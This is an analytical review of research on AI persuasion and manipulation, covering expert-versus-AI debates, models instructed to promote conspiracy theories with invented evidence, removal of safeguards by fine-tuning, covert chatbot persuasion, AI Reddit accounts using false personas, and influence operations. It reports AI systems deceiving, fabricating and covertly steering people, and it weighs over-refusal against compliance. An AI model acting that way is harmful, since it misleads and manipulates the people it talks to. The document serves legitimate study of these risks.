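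Sabour and colleagues conclude that AI manipulation doesn't require sophisticated tactics or expertise. That goes further than their evidence, because even their simpler prompt was quite sophisticated. In it, they awarded the model points for steering people to the worst options, told it to reason about each person's beliefs and vulnerabilities, and gave it the results of a personality test. Few amateurs would think to do all of this. The trial supports the narrower conclusion that a list of tactics adds little to a prompt experts have already designed well.

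Another experiment used a simpler instruction and gave people a real choice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people choose an e-book to receive, after randomly marking a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When a search engine put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. When a chatbot listed them first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did. Results did not differ significantly between the five models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

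The researchers then added an instruction that an experienced manipulator might well include, telling the chatbot to be subtle and hide its intentions. This reduced the share of people who chose a sponsored book to 40.7% and the share who reported any bias from 22.3% to 14.6%. A seller who only wants one purchase would do better without the instruction, because most customers did not notice the bias even then. A seller who depends on repeat customers might prefer the subtle version because it is harder to notice. The user can therefore leave the sales technique to the model, but still has to decide how much risk of being caught to accept.

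The stakes in that experiment were low. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and roughly two-thirds of them did.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

Someone can know many manipulative tactics and still argue badly. Skilled persuaders must also notice what troubles the other person, choose a good example and respond quickly to objections. If models were poor at these skills, an amateur would have to guide them through each conversation.

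*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports the most demanding test of this so far, with 18,978 conversations between October 2025 and May 2026. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. In the experiments on political attitudes, every model was told to lead with facts and evidence, using the information prompt from the earlier British study. Participants discussed one of ten British policy issues by text, and the researchers did not tell them whether their partner was human.

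The human opponents ranged from members of the public to some of the world's best debaters. To find talented amateurs, the researchers held a four-round tournament with 1,154 people and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against AI. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The researchers let the debaters vote on which positions everyone would argue for, paid them for about eight hours of preparation and offered a top prize of £1,000. The 19 professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

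| Human persuaders | Opinion shift (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Human skill did make a difference, since the debaters moved opinion nearly twice as far as the laypeople. But AI moved it by about 13 points. By the researchers' estimates, no individual in the first two experiments was more persuasive than AI. The best, a debater, moved opinion by 9.9 points.

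The human persuaders did not benefit from a more personal style either. For 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that focused on information.

The researchers then tried to train the debaters to be more persuasive. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI, read its prompt, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance, and the AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive.

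The gap did close when the researchers limited the AI in one group of conversations to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and began responding in less than a second, while the debaters had written 54 words and taken about a minute and a half. With the limits in place, the estimated difference between the AI and the coached debaters was zero, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7 points either way. This fits the earlier evidence that AI persuades largely by supplying many factual claims.

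The limit on speed and length matters for misuse because a fraudster posing as a human can't send 300 words in under a second without looking suspicious. With human-like messages, the fraudster would lose AI's advantage over the best debaters. But the AI under this limit still performed as well as debaters who had trained for years and then received coaching. Those debaters moved opinion by 9.7 points, about twice as far as the randomly recruited laypeople, so matching them would be a large improvement for someone with no talent for persuasion.

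All of these comparisons are between a model working alone and a person working alone. They suggest that weak persuaders gain more than strong ones from handing the conversation to AI, since AI outperformed laypeople by 8.2 points and debaters by 4.6. But nobody asked the debaters to write prompts or edit the model's replies. An expert directing a model may be more persuasive than either alone, so skill could add more than these results suggest.

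### From opinions to donations

The researchers also ran a fundraising contest to test behaviour as well as opinion. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a company that had raised money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. Each participant received a £1 bonus, talked to either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, and then decided how much of the bonus to give to the charity.

Compared with a control group, the professional canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence. The difference was 14.7 pence, or 14.7 percentage points of the bonus. Claude persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more. Participants rated Claude as more empathetic than the canvassers.

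For this task, the researchers prompted Claude to explain what an individual donation would achieve, rather than to give as much information as possible, because they had previously found that dense information was less effective at getting people to act. A user who didn't know this might have copied the information-heavy prompt that worked for political opinions and raised less money. This is one of the few places in the evidence where knowledge of persuasion may have affected the result, although the researchers did not compare the two prompts on donations.

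The setting was also unfamiliar to the canvassers, who normally rely on speech and physical presence. Here they had to type to strangers and could not paste in prepared text. The experiment is good evidence about text conversations, which are what most fraudsters and online campaigners would use AI for, but weaker evidence about conversations on doorsteps or by phone.

Most of the effect on opinions disappeared. In September 2026, the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the canvassers nor Claude had a detectable effect on a new donation. An amateur would probably need to keep the conversation going to produce a lasting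 change, but not to get a single payment.

### Why an earlier review found no difference

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), published only months before, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. On average, AI was ahead by 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

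Part of the explanation is that the technology has changed. The review covers studies available by May 2025, and five of its twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are now very old. Another part is the format. Seven of the comparisons used a single written message, usually under 200 words. A model can't answer objections or supply many facts in one short message, so it loses much of its advantage over the debaters. The slowed-down AI that tied with the coached debaters was in a similar position. The two sets of results may therefore be consistent, with AI roughly matching people when both write short messages and beating them when it can write at its own speed and length.

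Hölbling and colleagues found that single messages performed worse than conversations, by 0.49 standard deviations, after accounting for the model and the subject. But they warn that this analysis estimates several effects from only twelve results. It also implies that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is a good reason not to rely on it.

Format can't fully explain AI's later lead, though. Nearly half of the review's participants came from two experiments by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, in which people held political conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For such conversations, the review's calculation implies almost no difference between AI and humans (0.442 − 0.221 − 0.236 = −0.015 standard deviations). The newer models, the information prompt or both probably account for some of the later lead, but the available studies don't separate their effects.

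One of the seven studies pointed towards the later results. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a ten-question quiz while a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a member of the public, tried to talk them into a particular answer, sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The human partners earned a bonus for succeeding. Quiz takers followed Claude's advice 67.5% of the time and the humans' advice 59.9% of the time. The gap was larger when the partner argued for a wrong answer, with quiz takers following Claude 45.7% of the time and the humans 35.4%.

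In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, the overall difference from humans was not statistically significant, though DeepSeek was still better than humans at deception. The choice of model therefore mattered, even among systems released only months apart.

Claude's lead over the human partners also started at about 13 points but shrank by about one point with each further question. Most of the decline came from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers who stayed confident of the right answer despite Claude's efforts became less willing to follow its advice later, but this didn't happen with human partners.

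Human skill may still matter in choosing when to lie. A practised con artist knows that one obvious lie can ruin weeks of work and might tell the model to stay truthful until the decisive moment. The quiz did not test this, because chance decided when the persuader had to lie. An amateur who uses a model to lie constantly may do well at first and then fail, especially if the target can check the answers.

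### Who wrote the prompts

Researchers wrote the prompts for all of these experiments, so the results measure what an amateur could achieve by copying an expert's instructions. Copying is easy because the information prompt is public, Sabour and colleagues published their manipulative prompts in full, and King says that Google DeepMind has released all the materials needed to repeat its studies.

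But an amateur has to know that such a prompt exists and recognise that it suits the task. This may not matter much for political opinions, since a plain request to persuade did about as well in the comparison by Chen, Kalla and Le. No comparable test of a plain request exists for donations, investments or personal decisions.

The researchers also supplied participants who had to keep talking to the model. Akbulut and colleagues required at least five exchanges, and Sabour and colleagues required at least ten. Outside a study, a stranger who receives an unexpected message can ignore it.

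For ethical reasons, the researchers only simulated harm. The investment funds and supplements were fictional, the emotional dilemmas belonged to imaginary people, and the largest real losses were a few pounds. People may guard their savings much more carefully than a £1 bonus. But real criminals can frighten people with a fake arrest warrant or keep up a false romance for months, which the researchers couldn't do. The results could therefore overstate or understate what happens outside the laboratory, and King cautions that they don't necessarily predict it.

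None of these studies ran the most direct test, which would be to give people with no background in persuasion a target outcome and a chatbot, and let them write their own instructions. Some would probably type one sentence and do nearly as well as the researchers. Others might ask for crude threats, persist with a prompt that isn't working, or give up when the model refuses. Nobody knows how many would fall into each group without such a test.

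## Whether model safeguards raise the skill floor

Copying an expert's prompt doesn't help a manipulator if the model refuses to follow it. If refusals were common, the manipulator would have to know how to defeat safeguards, however persuasive the model was. One way to check whether safeguards have this effect is to give the same instructions to an ordinary model and to a copy without its safeguards.

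### One model with and without its safeguards

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with GPT-4o, as part of four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as that the US government was behind the 9/11 attacks, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 went on to talk with the model. The researchers had told it to argue for or against the theory, and participants rated the theory again afterwards. An automated fact-checker rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

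In the first experiment, people talked to a version of GPT-4o that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, had trained to stop refusing requests. The second used OpenAI's public version, and the third used the public version with an instruction to make only accurate claims.

| | Safeguards removed | Public version | Public version, told to be accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,092 | 814 | 818 |
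| Conversations in which the model tried to promote the theory | 97% | 97% | 85% |
| Change in belief after promotion (points) | +13.6 | +11.9 | +4.6 |
| Change in belief after debunking (points) | −12.1 | −12.9 | −11.0 |
| Share of claims rated false when promoting | 27% | 23% | 6% |

GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories as readily with OpenAI's safeguards as without them. Its effect on belief was 1.7 points smaller with the safeguards in place, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 3.9). The safeguards may have weakened the persuasion a little, but a user with the expertise to remove them would have gained a few points at most.

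The researchers told the model to argue as a confident expert, to persist if the conversation wandered, and to invent evidence if that would help. These instructions were more elaborate than most amateurs would write, but this is still plain prompting, since the user only had to be willing to ask for lies and didn't need a trick to disguise the request.

Participants also had little sense that something was wrong. They rated the promoting model's arguments stronger than the debunking model's, said they had learned more from it, and did not consider it more biased.

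The average change doesn't show how many people moved a long way. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Hearing the case for a theory mostly left undecided people thinking that it might have some merit. That could be enough to spread doubt about a vaccine or an election result, but perhaps not to get someone to act on a belief when that requires real sacrifice.

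### What happened when the model had to be accurate

Instructing the model to use only accurate claims reduced the effect of promotion by more than half and left debunking about as effective as before. One reason is that the model did not argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations. Costello and colleagues read 60 of these and found that the model often began by presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in such conversations, although the model had been instructed to increase it.

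When the model did argue for the theory, it was about 64% as effective as without the accuracy instruction. That alone would have reduced the effect from 11.9 points to roughly 8, and the conversations that backfired account for the rest of the reduction.

Some of the effect remained because true statements can mislead. Someone arguing that the moon landings were faked can correctly say that NASA erased its original Apollo 11 tapes, and leave out that good copies of the broadcast exist. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, and it is hard to police because checking each sentence turns up no errors. Paltering may also explain a result from the second experiment, in which the model was free to lie. Belief rose by 11.5 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, almost exactly the average for all conversations.

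The second and third experiments are not cleanly comparable, because the researchers recruited the two groups separately and the average age was 59 in the second and 48 in the third. They also treat the third experiment's results as exploratory because they did not preregister it separately. But a fall of seven points is large, and the change in the model's behaviour is a plausible cause.

A more basic weakness of the accuracy instruction as a safeguard is that a manipulator who writes the model's instructions can leave it out. Costello and colleagues present it as a proof of concept, not a defence against determined misuse. A developer would have to train the same habit into the model itself for it to have any effect on a malicious user.

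### Corrections after the conversation

For ethical reasons, the researchers corrected everyone the model had tried to mislead. Participants read a notice that the AI might have used false information, then talked to a new instance of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript, including the instructions behind the deception, and rebutted each false claim. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, leaving people less convinced than at the start.

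This means the beliefs could still be corrected, at least a few minutes after they formed. Outside a study, though, nobody has a list of the people a manipulator has talked to or a transcript of what each heard, and any correction might come weeks later.

A target who asked another chatbot would probably get good information. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. They asked popular chatbots questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia, and the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines. A manipulator therefore can't rely on the chatbots that people already use, and has to get targets talking to one that follows the manipulator's instructions. But targets would only ask another chatbot if they saw a reason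 to check what they had heard, and the participants in the conspiracy experiments did not see one.

### Four newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its compliance might reflect old safeguards. In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four much newer models with their normal safeguards in place. The instructions again allowed the models to invent evidence.

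| Model | Tried to promote the theory | Change in belief (points) | Share of claims rated false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 4% |

Three of the models were at least as willing to lie as GPT-4o had been, and shifted people's beliefs further. GPT-5.2, by contrast, openly refused in 15.6% of conversations and argued against the theory it was supposed to promote in another 62.5%. Someone who used it to spread a conspiracy theory would, on average, have made people more sceptical of that theory.

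A low skill floor therefore depends partly on developers' choices. GPT-5.2 was one of the most capable models available at the time, so OpenAI could build a persuasive model without letting users direct it at any target they chose. The experiment doesn't identify what OpenAI did differently or how much skill a user would need to get around it. GPT-5.2 may have reacted to the explicit permission to invent evidence, in which case an amateur who never thought to mention lying could have got further than the researchers did.

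One strict model also does little to raise the skill floor while others comply, because the floor depends on the most compliant model a user can reach. Someone refused by GPT-5.2 can open an account with another company in a few minutes, without any expertise. Having to switch may still discourage people who are only mildly interested, but not someone who expects to make money.

The fourth experiment also suggests a limit unrelated to safeguards, which is that a manipulator can't rely on targets to spread a theory, even when they have come to believe it. Participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would share a post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points. After promotion, it rose by only about 9 points with Claude and Grok, which could be due to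 chance, and did not clearly rise with Gemini. The posts were imaginary, so what people would actually share may differ.

### Willingness depends on the topic

Conspiracy theories about chemtrails or the moon landings may seem harmless enough for developers to let models promote them. Kowal and colleagues at FAR.AI built the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation to test which claims models will try to persuade people of. It covers 600 statements in six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, AI escaping human control, and acts that almost everyone agrees are wrong, such as torture and human trafficking. Each conversation starts with a simulated person who strongly rejects the statement. The conspiracy experiments used this evaluation's automated judge to measure persuasion attempts.

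In 2025 tests, every model argued for all the harmless statements, and most argued for nearly all the controversial ones and the conspiracy theories. The models differed in the last category, where several refused almost every time, including Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and the small open-weight Llama 3.1 8B. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to argue the case around 30% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 59% of the time.

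GPT-4o's willingness also varied by subject within that category. The model tried to persuade people to commit torture in 91% of cases and mass murder in 48%. A developer would have no obvious reason to want that difference, which suggests that it was an accident of training.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o for direct help with the same acts, and it refused all 100 requests. Yet it had usually helped when a user wanted to talk somebody else into an attack. OpenAI had probably trained the model to recognise requests for criminal help and paid less attention to requests for incitement, which could do as much damage.

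These rates are approximate because an AI judged what counted as an attempt. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 84% of a deliberately difficult sample. When Kowal and colleagues tried five judges on the same conversations, GPT-4o's rate on the harmful topics ranged from 56% to 65%.

Some newer models attempt harmful persuasion less often than their earlier versions, and others attempt it more often. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the clearly harmful statements. The two models also refused 15–20% of the time on conspiracy theories and on AI escaping control, where earlier versions had almost never refused. Gemini 3 Pro, however, attempted to persuade on about 90% of the harmful topics, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The figure was still 75% without the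 sentences in the prompt that presented the task as a study and urged the model to try hard.

Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell to about 25% when the researchers set it to reason for longer. A similar setting made no difference on the other two models. Rates jumped up and down between successive releases of Gemini Pro, with no trend towards more refusals. Google could presumably have matched its competitors, so the results suggest that developers have to test for this behaviour with each release or it can return unnoticed.

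Researchers can't ethically try to talk real people into terrorism, so nobody has measured how often such attempts would work or how much skill success would take. The 2025 tests also found that models made fewer attempts to persuade as a conversation went on, because they drifted onto other subjects or began to agree with the other person. If an amateur leaves a model to run a long recruitment on its own, the model may stray from the task.

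### Why manipulation is hard to refuse

Even if a company can get refusals close to 100% on torture, it would struggle to do the same for all manipulation, because most manipulative requests look like legitimate ones. A request for nerve agent instructions is alarming whoever sends it, but a request for an urgent, affectionate message asking a grandmother for £800 could come from a fraudster or from a grandson who has lost his wallet abroad, and the right reply would be the same text.

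Many ordinary jobs involve one-sided or emotional persuasion. Advertisers and charities appeal to emotion, candidates want speeches that leave out the other side's best points, and debating coaches ask for the strongest case for a view they reject. A novelist may need a character who lies convincingly. Whether any of these texts manipulates someone depends on whether its claims are true, who will read it, and what they will be told about where it came from, and the model usually lacks this information.

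Anthropic, for example, tests whether its models refuse harmful election requests and still help with legitimate ones. *An update on our election safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test with 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to create misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8% of them.

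Opus 4.6, from the same generation as Sonnet 4.6, promoted conspiracy theories in 97% of conversations. The two results are compatible because they concern different requests. Anthropic prohibits deceptive political campaigns and misleading information about voting, and its models have evidently learned to recognize both. A false story about chemtrails falls under neither prohibition, so a near-perfect score on election requests is weak evidence of how a model handles deception on other subjects.

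Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 declined all but one of the 300 harmful election requests and none of the harmless ones. In longer conversations where a simulated user kept pushing, the company's five most recent models responded appropriately 88% to 93% of the time. Repeated pushing takes patience more than expertise, so the safeguards are a weaker barrier than they appear to be in the single-request test.

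Two cases from those tests show how little separates a safe response from one that aids misuse. In one, a user asked for a scene in a novel involving a deceptive phone call about polling places. Mythos 5.1 helped with the scene but did not write the caller's script, because the script would work just as well on real voters. In the other, a user repeatedly asked for a list of supporters with fabricated identities. The model kept refusing, but its refusals described how someone could assemble one.

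Anthropic treats open political argument differently. Another of its tests includes requests to convince the user of a political position, and the company counts refusing them as a failure. Mythos 5.1 refused 2.1% of those political prompts, down from 5.1% for Mythos 5. Anthropic has deliberately kept the skill floor low for a campaigner who wants one-sided arguments about immigration.

The same document suggests that newer models may not follow GPT-5.2's example. Mythos 5.1 is more willing than other recent Claude models to follow instructions to state things it knows are false when it judges the harm to be low. This may be useful for role-play or fiction, but it could also help a manipulator.

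Refusing anything that resembles manipulation, instead of drawing these distinctions, would block a lot of legitimate work and might not stop much misuse. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no relationship between how often they refused harmless requests that looked risky and how often they complied with harmful ones. Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones. Llama 3 8B refused a request for a website about debatable topics. Models that refuse this much seem to react to suspicious words, which a manipulator can avoid more easily than an honest user who doesn't know what triggered the refusal.

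Developers also have limited effort to put into safeguards, and they have concentrated it on risks other than manipulation. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, which allow the company to offer Fable to everyone. In those areas, a developer can name particular kinds of knowledge to withhold. For manipulation, companies rely more on watching for patterns of abuse across an account, which is how Anthropic found the scams and influence operations in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026).

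### Models whose safeguards anyone can remove

None of these measures restricts someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. Anyone who has a model's parameters can train it further until it stops refusing, and no company can see this happen or cut off access. Refusals can even weaken by accident. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that some models refused less after further training on harmless material.

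Kowal and colleagues point out that training such a model takes technical skill, which may deter some people. But once somebody shares the trained model, others can use it without that skill, as with a scoring model for persuasion. Dalmiere and colleagues, for example, began with a model that someone else had already altered.

For many purposes, a manipulator doesn't need to remove a model's safeguards. In a student project in January 2026, Begmuratov asked four open-weight models to promote 100 conspiracy theories, and with their original safeguards in place, they tried to do so in 85–100% of cases. Removing safeguards matters more for extreme topics, where a model such as Llama 3.1 8B normally refuses. In FAR.AI's tests of GPT-4o, for example, training away the safeguards raised the rate of attempts from 48% to 93% on mass murder and from 67% to 100% on human trafficking.

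Small open-weight models are somewhat less persuasive than leading commercial ones, although retraining can close part of the gap. Someone who wants to promote an ordinary falsehood has little reason to use one while several leading commercial models will comply on request. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 would almost always refuse to help a violent group's recruiter, so an altered open-weight model may be the recruiter's easiest alternative. In that case, the skill floor is the skill needed to find and run such a model.

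## Reaching an audience: what still limits political influence

A persuasive model that follows every instruction is of little use to a manipulator who has no audience. In politics, finding willing listeners may take most of the effort, because few people seek out arguments about policy, especially with strangers.

### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested what happens when nobody steers people towards the subject. They built a chatbot service similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota by email. For four weeks, the voters used it for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims, and their trust in it rose slightly. In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of the voters into three groups.

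For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It could raise the subject only when a conversation about something like jobs or savings offered a natural opening, and at most once per conversation. Another group used the chatbot without this instruction. So did the third group, but during the final survey they also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their mind. The researchers paid everyone to have at least ten conversations a week.

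| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.000 to 0.069 | 0.305 to 0.412 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in an imaginary ballot (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Increase in seeming to "try to persuade" (standard deviations) | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The overt conversation moved people about ten times as far as eight weeks of covert persuasion, whose effect was barely distinguishable from zero.

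One reason is that the covert chatbot rarely had a chance to persuade users about basic income. It mentioned the topic in about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had encountered it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggestions for economic conversations on the home page, but 40% of the group still never encountered the topic.

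Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because it would come up more easily than most political issues. Everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5% of conversations on their service, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. They also cite Anthropic figures for September 2026 showing that about one in 200 American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation.

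Lack of exposure explains only part of the tenfold gap, however. Among people who heard the argument because of the covert instruction, attitudes moved by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. Reaching everyone would therefore have roughly doubled the effect, but only to about a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation (0.068 / 0.36).

The covert arguments were short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. The effect may also have faded by the time of the survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect on those who heard the argument was 0.14. But those people may differ from the rest, so the comparison is only suggestive. Repetition did not seem to increase the effect. The third of the group whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings heard 2.4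 times as many covert arguments as the third with the fewest, but their views shifted no more.

A smaller test on the same service suggests that the covert approach works better when people are already discussing the subject. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media, and told the chatbot to present it favourably to some of them. This moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later.

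People in the covert persuasion group were also more likely to consider the chatbot biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it after the study. These differences were small (around 0.12 standard deviations), and people did not use the chatbot measurably less during the eight weeks. A company that tried harder to persuade users would presumably lose more of them.

The experiment represents a company that secretly changes its own chatbot's instructions. Such a change takes almost no skill, but few people control a chatbot that thousands of others use every week. The experiment doesn't represent a hostile actor who invents identities, seeks out people who are already arguing about politics, or spends weeks befriending one target. The instruction it used was also deliberately restrained, the researchers did not train the models to persuade, and participants knew they were in a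 study.

### Voters in a campaign and strangers on Reddit

Basic income was not an election issue, and people might respond differently to arguments about candidates they already know. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested this in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025). During national election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot that supported one of the leading candidates. Simon writes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) that the conversations changed candidate preferences more than traditional video advertisements do, and that much of the effect came from relevant facts and evidence.

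This is good evidence that AI can shift opinions about real candidates during a campaign. But the comparison with advertisements favours the chatbot, because Lin and colleagues' participants had agreed to take part, while an advertisement can reach people who never agreed to watch it. The experiments don't show how many voters would talk to a partisan chatbot if nobody had recruited them.

An unauthorised experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich came closer to what a covert manipulator would do. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they ran 34 AI accounts that posted more than 1,500 comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), which analyses the comments, the AI tailored them to individual users after inferring their gender, age, ethnicity and politics from their posting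 histories.

The AI also lied about who was writing. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, lists personas that included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users for changing people's minds. In an OpenAI test that didn't deceive forum users, paid raters put arguments by the same model, GPT-4o, at about the 78th percentile. The two tests measured success differently, so comparing them doesn't show how much the false identities helped.

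The Zurich researchers told the forum's moderators only after the experiment ended. Reddit banned the accounts, its chief legal officer called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the paper was never formally published.

For four months, AI-run accounts posing as people argued successfully with strangers who had not agreed to take part in a study. This was a more realistic test of deception than any survey experiment. But r/ChangeMyView made it very easy to reach an audience, because its users ask for counterarguments and will read long ones. The same comments under a football video would probably have reached few readers and persuaded even fewer.

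### How far AI-assisted influence operations spread

Governments and hired propagandists have to find audiences without such a forum. The usual measure of their success is the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo (2020) designed for investigators who can see where a message travels but not what its readers think. Its six categories are based on how far a message spreads beyond the place where the operators planted it. OpenAI has used the scale to rate many of the operations it has found on ChatGPT.

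| Category | How far the message spreads | Operations that OpenAI placed there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Chinese posts about American data centres and tariffs |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | Accounts linked to "Focus Lens News" |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Russia's Rybar network; a fake Israeli think tank |
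| 4 | Mainstream media | Campaigns in Argentina and Africa; Iranian fake journalists |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people | A Russian front organisation in Latin America |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | None of these operations |

Nimmo's scale measures potential impact, because a message has to reach people before it can influence them. A high category therefore doesn't mean that anybody changed their mind. In Nimmo's example, Russian operatives organised two opposing rallies in Houston in 2016 and advised demonstrators to bring guns, which put the operation in Category 6. Yet fewer than a dozen people joined the anti-Muslim rally, about 60 opposed them, and nobody was hurt.

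The clearest evidence about what limits reach comes from a cluster of accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, after which six X accounts each posted one. The most popular tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, got more than 150,000 views, while the least popular, from an account with 827 followers, got 57.

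The writing is unlikely to explain a more than 2,500-fold difference between the six tweets, because they came from the same model, user and prompt. Six is a tiny sample, though, and some may have been better written than others. OpenAI concluded that follower count was probably decisive. LAist quotes Nimmo making the same point about an earlier set of operations, in which AI helped with volume and translation but did not solve the problem of distribution.

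A large workforce doesn't guarantee an audience either. The same OpenAI report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who wanted to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign, which apparently went ahead without it. The wider programme had hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and its own copies of Chinese AI models. Yet none of the campaign's YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views, and its most popular image on the art site Pixiv had 108. By the user's own account, platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

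### What the more successful operations had

In October 2026, OpenAI reported two operations that had spread much further. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes them as the first high-impact campaigns the company had reported, although OpenAI had placed two others at the low end of Category 4 in February.

The Russian operation, which OpenAI rated 5, ran a fake research organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center, led by an invented woman named Mia Clark. It spread a fake recording of Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia, it released another in which a water company employee seemed to reveal that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water. The Bolivian government denied the claim.

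ChatGPT helped with this operation, but much of its work was administrative. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that the operatives used it to update their bosses on matters including wages, hiring and firing. They had recruited local researchers who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), those employees produced much of the centre's published material themselves. An amateur with a chatbot could fake a recording, but would find it much harder to run an office of unwitting staff on another continent.

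The Iranian operation depended more directly on AI writing. Its operators invented at least seven journalists and pitched articles about the war between the United States and Iran to real publications. Almost 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets, most of them small or medium-sized. OpenAI rated the operation 4, but the articles often attracted few comments or shares.

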